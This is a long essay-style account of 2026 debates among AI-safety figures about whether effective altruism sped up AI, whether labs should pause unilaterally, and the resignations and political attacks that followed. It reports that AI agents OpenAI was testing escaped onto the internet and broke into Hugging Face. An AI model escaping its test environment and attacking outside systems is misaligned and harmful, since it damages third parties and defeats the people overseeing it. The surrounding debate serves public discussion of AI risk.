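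His most specific charge was about the burden of proof. He wrote that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" behaved as if alignment were under control unless somebody proved it impossible, but assumed that governments couldn't agree to stop unless somebody proved they could. In engineering, the burden is on the builder, who has to show that a bridge is safe.

Bensinger normally hesitates to blame people for speeding up AI, because somebody else might have done the same. He thought this excuse was weaker for EAs because they are unusual. Ordinary scientists in their place would probably have blurted out their worries, and voters and politicians often want to ban a technology that frightens them.

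The burden-of-proof charge fits some of what EAs said before 2023, when many assumed that China would build AGI regardless and few tried to find out whether that was true. But EAs applied a double standard only if they demanded stronger evidence for a treaty than for alignment. Someone who looked hard at both and honestly found alignment more promising did not shift the burden of proof. Bensinger's post quoted nobody, so readers couldn't tell whether EAs had applied a double standard or compared the two fairly.

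### Alexander's reply

Alexander denied that EAs hide their fears. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% on his blog, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and had wished there were five or ten years left before AGI. According to Alexander, these people don't believe that every plan except a pause is hopeless, and that is why they don't say so.

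Most of his reply described what would have happened without EA. If MIRI and its allies had got their way, he wrote, Anthropic would not exist and nobody worried about safety would have joined an AI company. OpenAI, Meta and xAI would be racing each other, with safety teams that did little more than stop chatbots from saying bad words. No head of a leading company would be begging politicians to take AI risk seriously. Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, would not have a large amount of computing power for alignment research.

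Meta and xAI both came close to the leading AI companies. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and a year later xAI's matched OpenAI's o3. But both companies were building on what others had already done, and might have taken much longer on their own.

Alexander also overstated what his opponents wanted. According to *AI #164*, Yudkowsky has long declined to tell alignment researchers at Anthropic or Google whether they should quit, because he considers it a difficult decision they must make for themselves.

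Alexander drew particular criticism for counting it as good news that Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence, had $50 billion for what Alexander called a secret alignment project. A commenter pointed out that the company had apparently never published anything about how it would make AI safe, and seemed to have hired nobody known for thinking carefully about the problem. Alexander kept his opinion, partly because he thought Sutskever had tried to remove Altman mostly for the sake of safety. OpenAI's board had not presented the dismissal that way.

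Alexander then accused MIRI in turn, saying that it had introduced DeepMind to the company's funders, drawn Altman and Musk into AI, and told Silicon Valley that whoever built superintelligence first would be enormously powerful. There is good evidence for part of this. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI and inspired one of DeepMind's founders. Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* identifies the founder as Shane Legg, who came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Yudkowsky still wanted to hasten superintelligence at that time, so his influence on Legg did not come from a badly worded warning.

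Bensinger calls it a myth that MIRI started the AI boom. He doubts that MIRI sped AI up on balance, and says the fear of doing so has constrained everything he has written in his thirteen years there. That caution was real, but it doesn't change the fact that Yudkowsky made an introduction in 2010. But MIRI's mistakes are a poor defence of EA, because Open Philanthropy is no less responsible for what it did in 2017 even if MIRI helped to start the race.

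### Who believed what

Shlegeris thought both men had badly misrepresented other people's beliefs. He doubted that Bensinger had ever spent forty hours discussing these questions with the people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy. He thought Bensinger had wrongly grouped them with Anthropic's leaders. Shlegeris agreed that Anthropic's leaders distrust arguments about dangers nobody has yet observed, and he thought it somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of the double standard on proof. But he said that Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and their colleagues had spent years thinking through those dangers, and that he had never felt pressure from them to play down his own concerns. By his account, people who argued that MIRI should have less influence mainly said that it was wrong about AI and bad at persuading anyone.

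Shlegeris corrected Alexander too, saying that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5%, a position Shlegeris considers indefensible. Alexander had suggested that Amodei sometimes writes awkwardly about the danger because MIRI has put people off the subject. Shlegeris replied that Amodei's main audience has never heard of MIRI and finds it hard to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years.

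Habryka thought Bensinger had exaggerated but was partly right. He considered the post a reasonably accurate description of Anthropic's leaders, and his best guess was that it also described Alexander Berger at Coefficient Giving and Zachary Robinson at the Centre for Effective Altruism. None of the people Shlegeris had defended still worked at Coefficient, so they no longer had much influence there. Habryka also rejected the idea that Anthropic and EA are separate groups. He estimated that about 55% of EA's safety workers, weighted by talent, work at Anthropic. Another commenter doubted that figure, which depends on Habryka's opinion of who is talented.

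Habryka and Shlegeris disagreed even about what Cotra had argued, although she has published a great deal. Habryka was fairly sure she used to argue for caution in what people say publicly about AI risk. Shlegeris didn't remember this and asked a chatbot to search her writings, but they disagreed about whether it had found anything relevant. Habryka said he could look for quotations himself, but it would take a long time and the remarks might have been private.

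Each side also felt that the other had broken a truce. Alexander complained that he felt like a "chump" for cooperating while MIRI attacked its allies. Bensinger asked why Amodei's criticism of MIRI's views in an essay counted as cooperation, while criticism of Amodei by MIRI's staff counted as betrayal.

A commenter compared this to a bargaining game in which two players each ask for a share of a pie. If their requests add up to 100% or less, each player gets what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. A 50-50 split and a 35-65 split are both stable, because neither player can gain by changing only their own request. The rules don't determine which split is fair, so each player can sincerely think the other is greedy.

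### What each side took back

Bensinger said he had turned a quick answer into a public post without giving its context. He apologised for sounding harsher than he meant to, and for seeming to condemn everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy. He also regretted mixing sarcasm into his summaries of other people's views. He agreed that his remark about governments and bans was too glib as an argument that a ban on superintelligence would be easy, and he doesn't believe it would be.

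Alexander withdrew his claim that MIRI had a communications strategy of undermining EAs. He had heard several of its staff say similar things and assumed they spoke for the organisation. He narrowed the complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and, to some extent, Yudkowsky. He also largely accepted Shlegeris's account of Amodei's views, though he thought Amodei saw a fairly high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. He still considered Amodei better than the person he had expected to end up running a leading AI company.

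Neither man gave up his main point. Bensinger still called the OpenAI grant a disaster, and he restated his complaint about Anthropic by asking what the public learns from the company's average statement, weighted by how prominently Anthropic displays it. This is a better charge than the original, because readers can test it by comparing Anthropic's statements without guessing at anyone's motives. Amodei gave his 25% figure for things going "really, really badly" because an interviewer asked for a number, and hardly anyone outside the field knows what that phrase means. He told lawmakers that long-term risks had an "abstract and distant nature", although he expected extremely powerful AI within years.

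In October, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) defended the companies against the suspicion that they exaggerate the danger to sell their products or keep out competitors. Alexander pointed out that their leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that the leaders' fear is sincere. But it doesn't answer Bensinger, who shares the fear and thinks Anthropic expresses it too mildly.

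### What extra time would have been worth

Alexander accepted that powerful AI might have come a couple of years later if safety-minded people had kept out of AI, but he called those years "pointless". He argued that what matters is how alert people are by the time AI becomes dangerous, and that people become alert because they see AI improving, so delaying the danger by two years would have delayed the alarm by two years as well.

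A simple model shows how much depends on this. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose EA brought dangerous AI *a* months closer, each lost month added *r* percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and the safety work that EA made possible removed *b* points. The net change in the risk is

*a* × *r* − *b*

If EA accelerated AI by 12 months, each month added 0.5 points of risk, and EA's benefit was a 5-point reduction, then EA raised the risk by one point (12 × 0.5 − 5 = 1). At 0.3 points a month, EA lowered the risk by 1.4 points (12 × 0.3 − 5 = −1.4). The harm and benefit are equal at 5 ÷ 12, or about 0.42 points a month. The table keeps the benefit at 5 points and varies the rest.

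| Months of acceleration | No risk added per month | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −5 | −4.7 | −4.1 | −3.5 |
| 12 | −5 | −3.8 | −1.4 | +1 |
| 24 | −5 | −2.6 | +2.2 | +7 |

Alexander's claim puts *r* at about zero. If he is right, any real benefit outweighs any amount of acceleration.

Some preparation has to wait for better AI. ChatGPT alarmed politicians more than any essay had, and methods such as debate turned out to need large models. But training researchers, negotiating a treaty and working out a theory take time however capable AI is. Suppose a month of progress on all preparation would remove 1 point of risk. If 30% of that progress depends on calendar time and the rest on how advanced AI is, losing a month adds 0.3 points of risk. If half depends on calendar time, it adds 0.5 points. In the 12-month example, Alexander's conclusion holds as long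 as calendar time's share is below about 42%, so he didn't need to call the extra years pointless.

Recent history partly supports him. Britain announced its AI safety institute within a year of ChatGPT's release, so governments can move quickly once they are frightened. But their alarm doesn't mean that the technical work is ready. Although language models are far stronger than in 2017, researchers have mostly not developed the harder methods that were supposed to follow RLHF.

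The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which months the world lost. Speeding it up in 2018 cut short a period when few people were working on its dangers, so a month of that period may not have been worth much. Habryka replied that people who worried about the risk could have used those years to draft treaties, prepare material for Congress and explain the danger in books and films. By his count, more than 200 of them instead went to work for Anthropic or tried to gain influence inside OpenAI. Early work can also have a large effect for its size, because later researchers build on it.

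Nobody knows how many months closer AGI was brought, either. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT brought it one to four weeks closer, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. A defender of the OpenAI grant had guessed that everyone with EA motives who worked at OpenAI together brought it six months to three years closer. If the benefit was 5 points, sixteen weeks of acceleration would do net harm only if each month added more than about 1.4 points of risk. Three years of acceleration would do net harm if each month added more than about 0.14 points.

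The benefit should also include only what would not have happened without the movement. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic doubted that the safety movement had made interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, start earlier or grow faster. If half of the 5 points of benefit would have happened anyway, the case with 12 months and 0.3 points a month changes from a net benefit of 1.4 points to a net harm of 1.1.

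Habryka has argued that anyone who blames the movement for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic must also credit it with equally indirect benefits, such as a community known for having worked on AI risk long before it was fashionable. He finds it plausible, but not obvious, that the movement's overall effect is negative. He is more confident that projects will do harm if they steer people into jobs that reward them for building stronger AI or gaining power, and will do good if they help others understand what is going on.

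### Ngo's argument about trust

Richard Ngo doesn't think he can do this kind of calculation reliably, and he trusts almost no one else in the field to do it. In *What just happened?*, published later that year, he says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. But he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals (he calls this "pessimization") can't be trusted with great power, and neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

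This argument rests on the fact that many safety researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and on the judgement that they did the reverse. It doesn't require an estimate of how much risk a month adds. Ngo uses "accountability" to mean honest public discussion, which people can then use to decide whom to work for and whom to fund. He includes his own conduct in that discussion. When he reread an old post that criticised the safety community's silence about AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against it, and he thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He doesn't consider safety researchers worse than other influential people. He thinks they care unusually sincerely about their effect on the world, and so have a better chance of learning from what happened.

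Ngo blames much of the failure on reasoning about marginal effects, meaning the difference one person's choice makes if everyone else's choices stay the same. He argues that the future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always imagine one in which the job they want does good. He compares such a person to an investor who says the market is in a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts. Other investors have the same plan, and each one who stays in makes the bubble bigger.

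Suppose a company needs 50 researchers to build a dangerous system, and 100 people are qualified. One person who refuses changes nothing, because 99 others remain. If 60 refuse, only 40 remain and the company can't build it. Each of the 60 could truthfully say that their choice made no difference, even though together they would have stopped the company from building the system.

Ngo wants people to choose as if they were deciding for many others, because some will copy them and others who think like them will reach the same decision. He also considers it more dangerous to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. Someone who chose this way would be less likely to join an unethical company to limit the harm it does, or to join a race because "we're the good guys".

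He also wants people to state which beliefs their decisions depend on, and to say so publicly when those beliefs change. He thinks Anthropic's staff and supporters could have responded better when the company moved to the front of AI development if Amodei had openly discussed his intention not to push AI forward. Amodei said in a 2022 interview that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, but he never said what would change his mind.

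Ngo warns that generosity and a vegan diet do not prove integrity, as Bankman-Fried's career showed. He puts more trust in people who criticise the powerful when few others will. His standard also applies to MIRI, since Yudkowsky feared careless AI companies but helped one of the first AI companies find funding. Ngo complains that neither Yudkowsky nor Karnofsky has published a proper account of his mistakes.

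### Objections to Ngo

If capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, as a commenter on Ngo's earlier post suggested, the outcome is weak evidence about anyone's character. A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients than her colleagues, and may still be the best person to operate. To show that safety researchers can't be trusted, Ngo needs evidence that they ignored warnings or deceived themselves. He has some, including his own confession and the fact that Christiano didn't publicly criticize OpenAI while working there, but it is much thinner than the evidence about the outcome.

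Others doubted that there was a better strategy. Another reply to Ngo was that a revolt inside an AI company might succeed if half the staff cared about the danger, but not if only 5% did, so safety researchers needed more allies before courage could do much good. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, so a few brave researchers would probably not have changed the company's course.

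This is also a problem for the rule about choosing on behalf of many people. If every safety-minded researcher refused to work for an AI company, the companies might slow down, or they might carry on with less careful staff, as Alexander fears. Deciding which is more likely requires the kind of large counterfactual judgement that Ngo says he can't make. His rule gives people a better question than "what difference will I make?", but they still need that judgement to answer it.

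A commenter pointed out that people can also deceive themselves when they reason from rules, by choosing the principle that suits them or interpreting it conveniently. Honesty, for example, might mean never lying, or it might mean giving people an accurate impression of everything important. Amodei could fully meet the first standard and still fail the second, which Bensinger applies to him. Another person replied that rules become hard to change once a community has adopted them, while evidence about consequences shifts all the time and can always justify a new plan.

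Anthropic's promise to pause supports both sides of the dispute. The company dropped the promise when keeping it became a disadvantage. But because it was a written rule, everyone could see the change and ask why, whereas a private intention to slow down if necessary could have disappeared without anyone noticing.

Ngo's own alternative may have the fault he criticizes. He wants researchers to pursue a deep scientific understanding of intelligence, and a reader objected that such an understanding would surely also help people build more capable AI. Ngo agreed that this was an important gap in his argument. He still expects such work to help alignment much more than capabilities, though the developers of RLHF had the same expectation of their work.

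The most practical objection came from a member of the Prague group that had withheld its ideas in 2023 and got no credit for it. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and later warned the public about the company. The Prague researcher pointed out that people listened to Kokotajlo partly because he had worked there. Someone with even better judgement who had never joined would have struggled to get noticed. The researcher also thought that most people who give up money and status for a principle will, over time, find reasons to believe the well-paid job is harmless. Another commenter was not persuaded, saying they could probably earn ten times as much working on capabilities but would much rather not die. Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to change how a few leaders behave, because a good example from them would make it easier for everyone else.

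## Resignations, political attacks and the argument over stopping unilaterally, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

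Dario Amodei signed the letter, along with four other Anthropic founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People with very different views could agree to it because it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Sam Altman said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

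### Coxon's resignation and those that followed

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic after a few months. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Coxon wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew more than 170 million views.

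Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the chance at 70% unless governments regulated AI or the companies slowed down together (Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*).

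Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He expected the pressure of the race to make companies skip steps later. His account is therefore weaker evidence against Anthropic than many headlines implied, but his argument was about how the race would affect any company in it.

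Other people soon left too. Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind's safety research, and Josh Engels said he had left the company for METR three weeks earlier, according to the Free Press Journal. Mowshowitz reported that Robert O'Callahan quit Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper. O'Callahan's departure slightly reduced the effort going into building AI, but the other two left Google DeepMind with fewer of the safety researchers it needs.

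On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which urged the government and the American companies to jointly limit the rate of AI development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued against a broad slowdown, and President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

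### The campaign against effective altruism

The administration and its allies blamed EA for the alarm. According to AFP, a White House memo accused the movement of preferring to save "shrimp over families", a jibe at its interest in animal welfare. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations pushing for tougher rules. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, argued in The Free Press that EAs were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. He cited Sam Bankman-Fried as an example of how talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest.

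The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed accusation. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by EAs to use the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a slowdown.

Many of the ties it lists are real. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn founded, and from the Future of Life Institute. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, also have many links to EA. The investigators included Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy and is married to Paul Christiano.

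Coxon had ties of his own. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. He had also belonged to the rationalist community in London, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

Coxon's resignation was well prepared. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted. Nathan Calvin of Encode and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo shared his posts within 15 minutes, although his account was less than a week old and had no followers. Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm had helped arrange his media appearances, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email that offered him for an interview on 9 September. On Fox News, Coxon had answered "Not at all" when the host asked whether he had worked with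 third parties. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that neither he nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires.

If that report is accurate, his answer on Fox was at least misleading. Coxon has also said that he decided on his own to leave and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. That could be true even if they helped him publicise his decision. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky but also Timnit Gebru, so it does not work only for EA. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel denounced the episode as media manipulation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), but still thought that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt.

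The claim of a single plan running from July to September is much weaker. The Stanford Review inferred a plan from the order of events and from who knew whom, but produced no message, payment or instruction connecting the letter, the investigation and the resignation. OpenAI's agents started the sequence, and people who had worried about such an event for ten years would have reacted quickly without a plan. The newspaper also treats an account on the EA Forum as a sign of allegiance, although anyone can open one and many of the movement's critics have. A reader could use the same method to conclude, without justification, that Sankar and the students were running a joint campaign because Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir and The Stanford Review.

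Calvin's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a plan to serve Anthropic. He helped spread an attack on the company in September and published his list of complaints about Anthropic in October. Mowshowitz similarly disputes the theory that the companies promote fear as marketing. He says they discourage employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can talk about it.

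Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded mildly, telling AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" that people sometimes misinterpreted them in good faith, and that the movement could better explain how it handles hard trade-offs. He saw the attention as an opportunity because it had made people curious about EA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA had no leader, even if its side of the story sometimes went untold as a result. These are reasonable answers to the charge that EA is a cult, but a fuller answer to the charge of coordination would have explained which groups had worked together in September and who had paid them.

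Prospect attacked from the left, complaining that reporters had accepted the industry's description of its own product. It quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and argued that rules designed for "a future fantasy" would distract from who holds power now. But by then Congress was asking about the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened.

### Alexander's case against SURA

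While outsiders accused EAs of a plot to stop AI, EAs and rationalists were arguing over whether anyone should stop unilaterally. At the start of November, Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that their worried employees, including those who work on safety, must quit, and that a worried country must ban or heavily restrict AI even if others continue.

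Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said in a June 2026 podcast interview, Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, that nobody could be "serious about safety and work at Anthropic". She called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined the company, a sellout.

Alexander does not oppose every pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published that March, he mocked people who treated every proposal for a verifiable agreement with China as a plan for America to stop alone. The blog's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes what an agreement would require. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and either country would eventually be able to halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares this to America's regulation of addictive medicines and guesses that it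 would raise chip prices by a few per cent.

He calls a global pause Plan A and uses Plan C for everything people might do without a pause. In Plan C, companies that care about safety try to reach very powerful AI ahead of other companies and use that lead to make it safe. The table follows the summary by Mowshowitz, who disagrees with the argument but tried to state it fairly.

| Alexander's argument | Mowshowitz's reply |
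|---|---|
| Many actions that make Plan A likelier reduce the chance of survival if Plan A fails | True in general, but often false of the actions in dispute |
| Plan C needs companies that care about alignment, while Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and ways to verify a pause | All of these help both plans, though not equally |
| SURA damages Plan C | True if everyone followed it, but unclear for each extra person who does |
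| Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C | True, and Alexander's strongest point |
| The right strategy is to support Plan A while preparing for Plan C | True for the world as a whole, but not obviously for each person or group |
| SURA makes sense only to someone who believes some of these: alignment is nearly hopeless, racing is wrong in itself, racing uses up valuable time, or resignations raise the alarm | The first is uncertain and the others are largely true, but SURA might be right even without them |
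| SURA makes even Plan A less likely | Probably false for each extra person who follows it |
| Rationalists and EAs have reached a consensus for SURA | False, since even a mild version is a minority view |
| **Conclusion:** SURA gives up Plan C to get the best chance of Plan A | Extreme versions might, but reasonable ones probably help both plans |

A rough calculation shows why people who accept most of Alexander's premises can still reject his conclusion. If *a* is the chance of a global pause, and *P* and *C* are the chances of surviving with and without one, the overall chance of survival is

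*a* × *P* + (1 − *a*) × *C*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause gives a 95% chance of survival, and that SURA raises the chance of a pause from 20% to 30% but lowers the chance of survival without one by five percentage points.

| Chance of surviving without a pause | Overall chance before SURA | Overall chance after SURA |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, falling to 85% | 91% | 88% |
| 60%, falling to 55% | 67% | 67% |
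| 20%, falling to 15% | 35% | 39% |

With these numbers, SURA does harm if Plan C would probably work and good if Plan C would probably fail, so someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about alignment has little to lose from SURA. Mowshowitz's objection holds even without that pessimism, because he doubts that a moderate version of SURA would damage Plan C at all. If frightened voters also make the companies more careful, there is no trade-off.

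Alexander told Oliver Habryka that a really good version of Plan C had more than a 90% chance of working. Habryka found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment during a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander explained that he had started from his overall 25% estimate of doom and lowered it by a little more than half, because such a plan would be much better than what he expects to happen. So he based the 90% on his general optimism, not on an account of what researchers would do in those months. Mowshowitz thinks some of Alexander's view of alignment is wrong, particularly the idea that models inherit virtue by learning to imitate people.

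### Limited pauses and the good guys

Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought Alexander had argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving proposes that one company stop its capabilities research on terms it defines itself, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would keep its staff but lose some of its lead. Irving also denies that a promise to stop if others do is always easier to obtain than a unilateral pause. A company that makes such a promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors have really stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

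This is the best of the replies because it fixes what Alexander found most reckless, the lack of a plan if the race continues. But if competitors know that the company will restart if nobody else stops, they can wait until it does.

The economist Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argued that safety takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead, and that a pause by the leaders would let riskier companies catch up. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. An AI company sponsored his post, though he says the sponsorship doesn't influence his views.

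Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He has admired Alexander since he was a teenager, and he based his objection on Alexander's own earlier argument that people should rely on methods that work better for whoever is right, such as honest debate, rather than methods that work equally well for anyone, such as force. Buterin puts racing in the same category as force, because every company and country can tell itself that it is the good one and had better get there first. If they all do, the result is the race that Plan C is supposed to survive. He thinks Alexander's plan leads to the same actions as the crudest American nationalism about AI.

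Buterin's rule shows why competitors would find Plan C so hard to trust. A Chinese company watching Anthropic widen its lead can't tell whether Anthropic means to use the lead for safety, and has good reason to speed up either way. But the rule doesn't show that a company would make anyone safer by stopping alone.

Much depends on Alexander's premise that Plan A will probably fail. A group led from Berkeley argued in October that a pause of at least ten years was feasible if world leaders wanted one and could trust that others were pausing too. In *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026) explains that factories would stop making chips that can train powerful models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, while governments would gradually retire most or all of the old stock. Anyone who stole the new chips could not practically use them to train a frontier model.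 The group assumed that leaders were willing, so its report strengthens the technical case for Plan A but does not reduce the political doubt.

Katja Grace, whose 2022 essay had asked why so few people considered slowing AI down, disagreed with colleagues who worried about stopping it too much. She wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that stopping AI too little matters far more. She found it especially odd to fear that humanity might never restart AI development after stopping, since people are unlikely to forget about something so useful.

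### What gave the warnings their force

Coxon said little that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't already said publicly. He got more attention partly because he had helped to build the models, and because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed what he said. This supports the view that insiders can warn the world more effectively than outsiders. But EA hadn't recommended these companies for the kind of work Coxon did. He moved from pretraining to safety research only a week before he left, and 80,000 Hours had advised most readers to avoid jobs that mainly made AI more capable.

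Hubinger, a senior safety researcher, is a much better example of the original plan. But Amodei had already publicly put the chance of disaster at 25%, so a 10% estimate from Anthropic became news only because Coxon had just resigned. On this evidence, Alexander was wrong to doubt that resignations raise awareness, though they worked better because someone credible had stayed and agreed.

Public arguments about AI risk had already influenced some politicians. According to Mowshowitz, Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In September he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arrived to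 meet one representative and found about six coming by to ask how much time was left.

The quieter strategy supplied expertise to lawmakers. The witnesses at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI included the president of METR, the head of the testing group Apollo Research, and Kokotajlo. An observer reported that senators from both parties knew the details of the Hugging Face attack and understood why AI that builds its own successors might become harder to control.

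The attack probably mattered more than any of these people. Senators could question witnesses about an actual break-in, and neither the insiders nor the campaigners had caused it. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole year before, but it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

### Amodei's proposals and the pace of AI

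On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for legislation to include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Big companies can afford inspections more easily than small ones, so the suspicion has some basis, but a compulsory wait would delay the company with the strongest model the most.

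Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This was a small unilateral stop by a company that in February had dropped its promise to pause alone, and it gave up some of the lead that Plan C depends on.

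Anthropic gave up very little by delaying training. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo heads, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that training is delayed. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime, and its decision doesn't oblige competitors to wait. The 14-day rule also sets a much shorter wait than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

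In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). But by 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had released two new models, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Anthropic had also warned investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*.

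The companies haven't agreed on what to slow down, either. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI proposed to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits that they could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models far more capable through reinforcement learning.

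In a July 2026 episode of his podcast, Shapira replayed a January interview in which Hassabis said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. By the autumn, Amodei, Altman and Musk had also called for a slower pace. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson had pointed out in September that if advancing more cautiously is always more dangerous because somebody less careful might catch up, as Anthropic reasoned, nothing could ever make the company stop.
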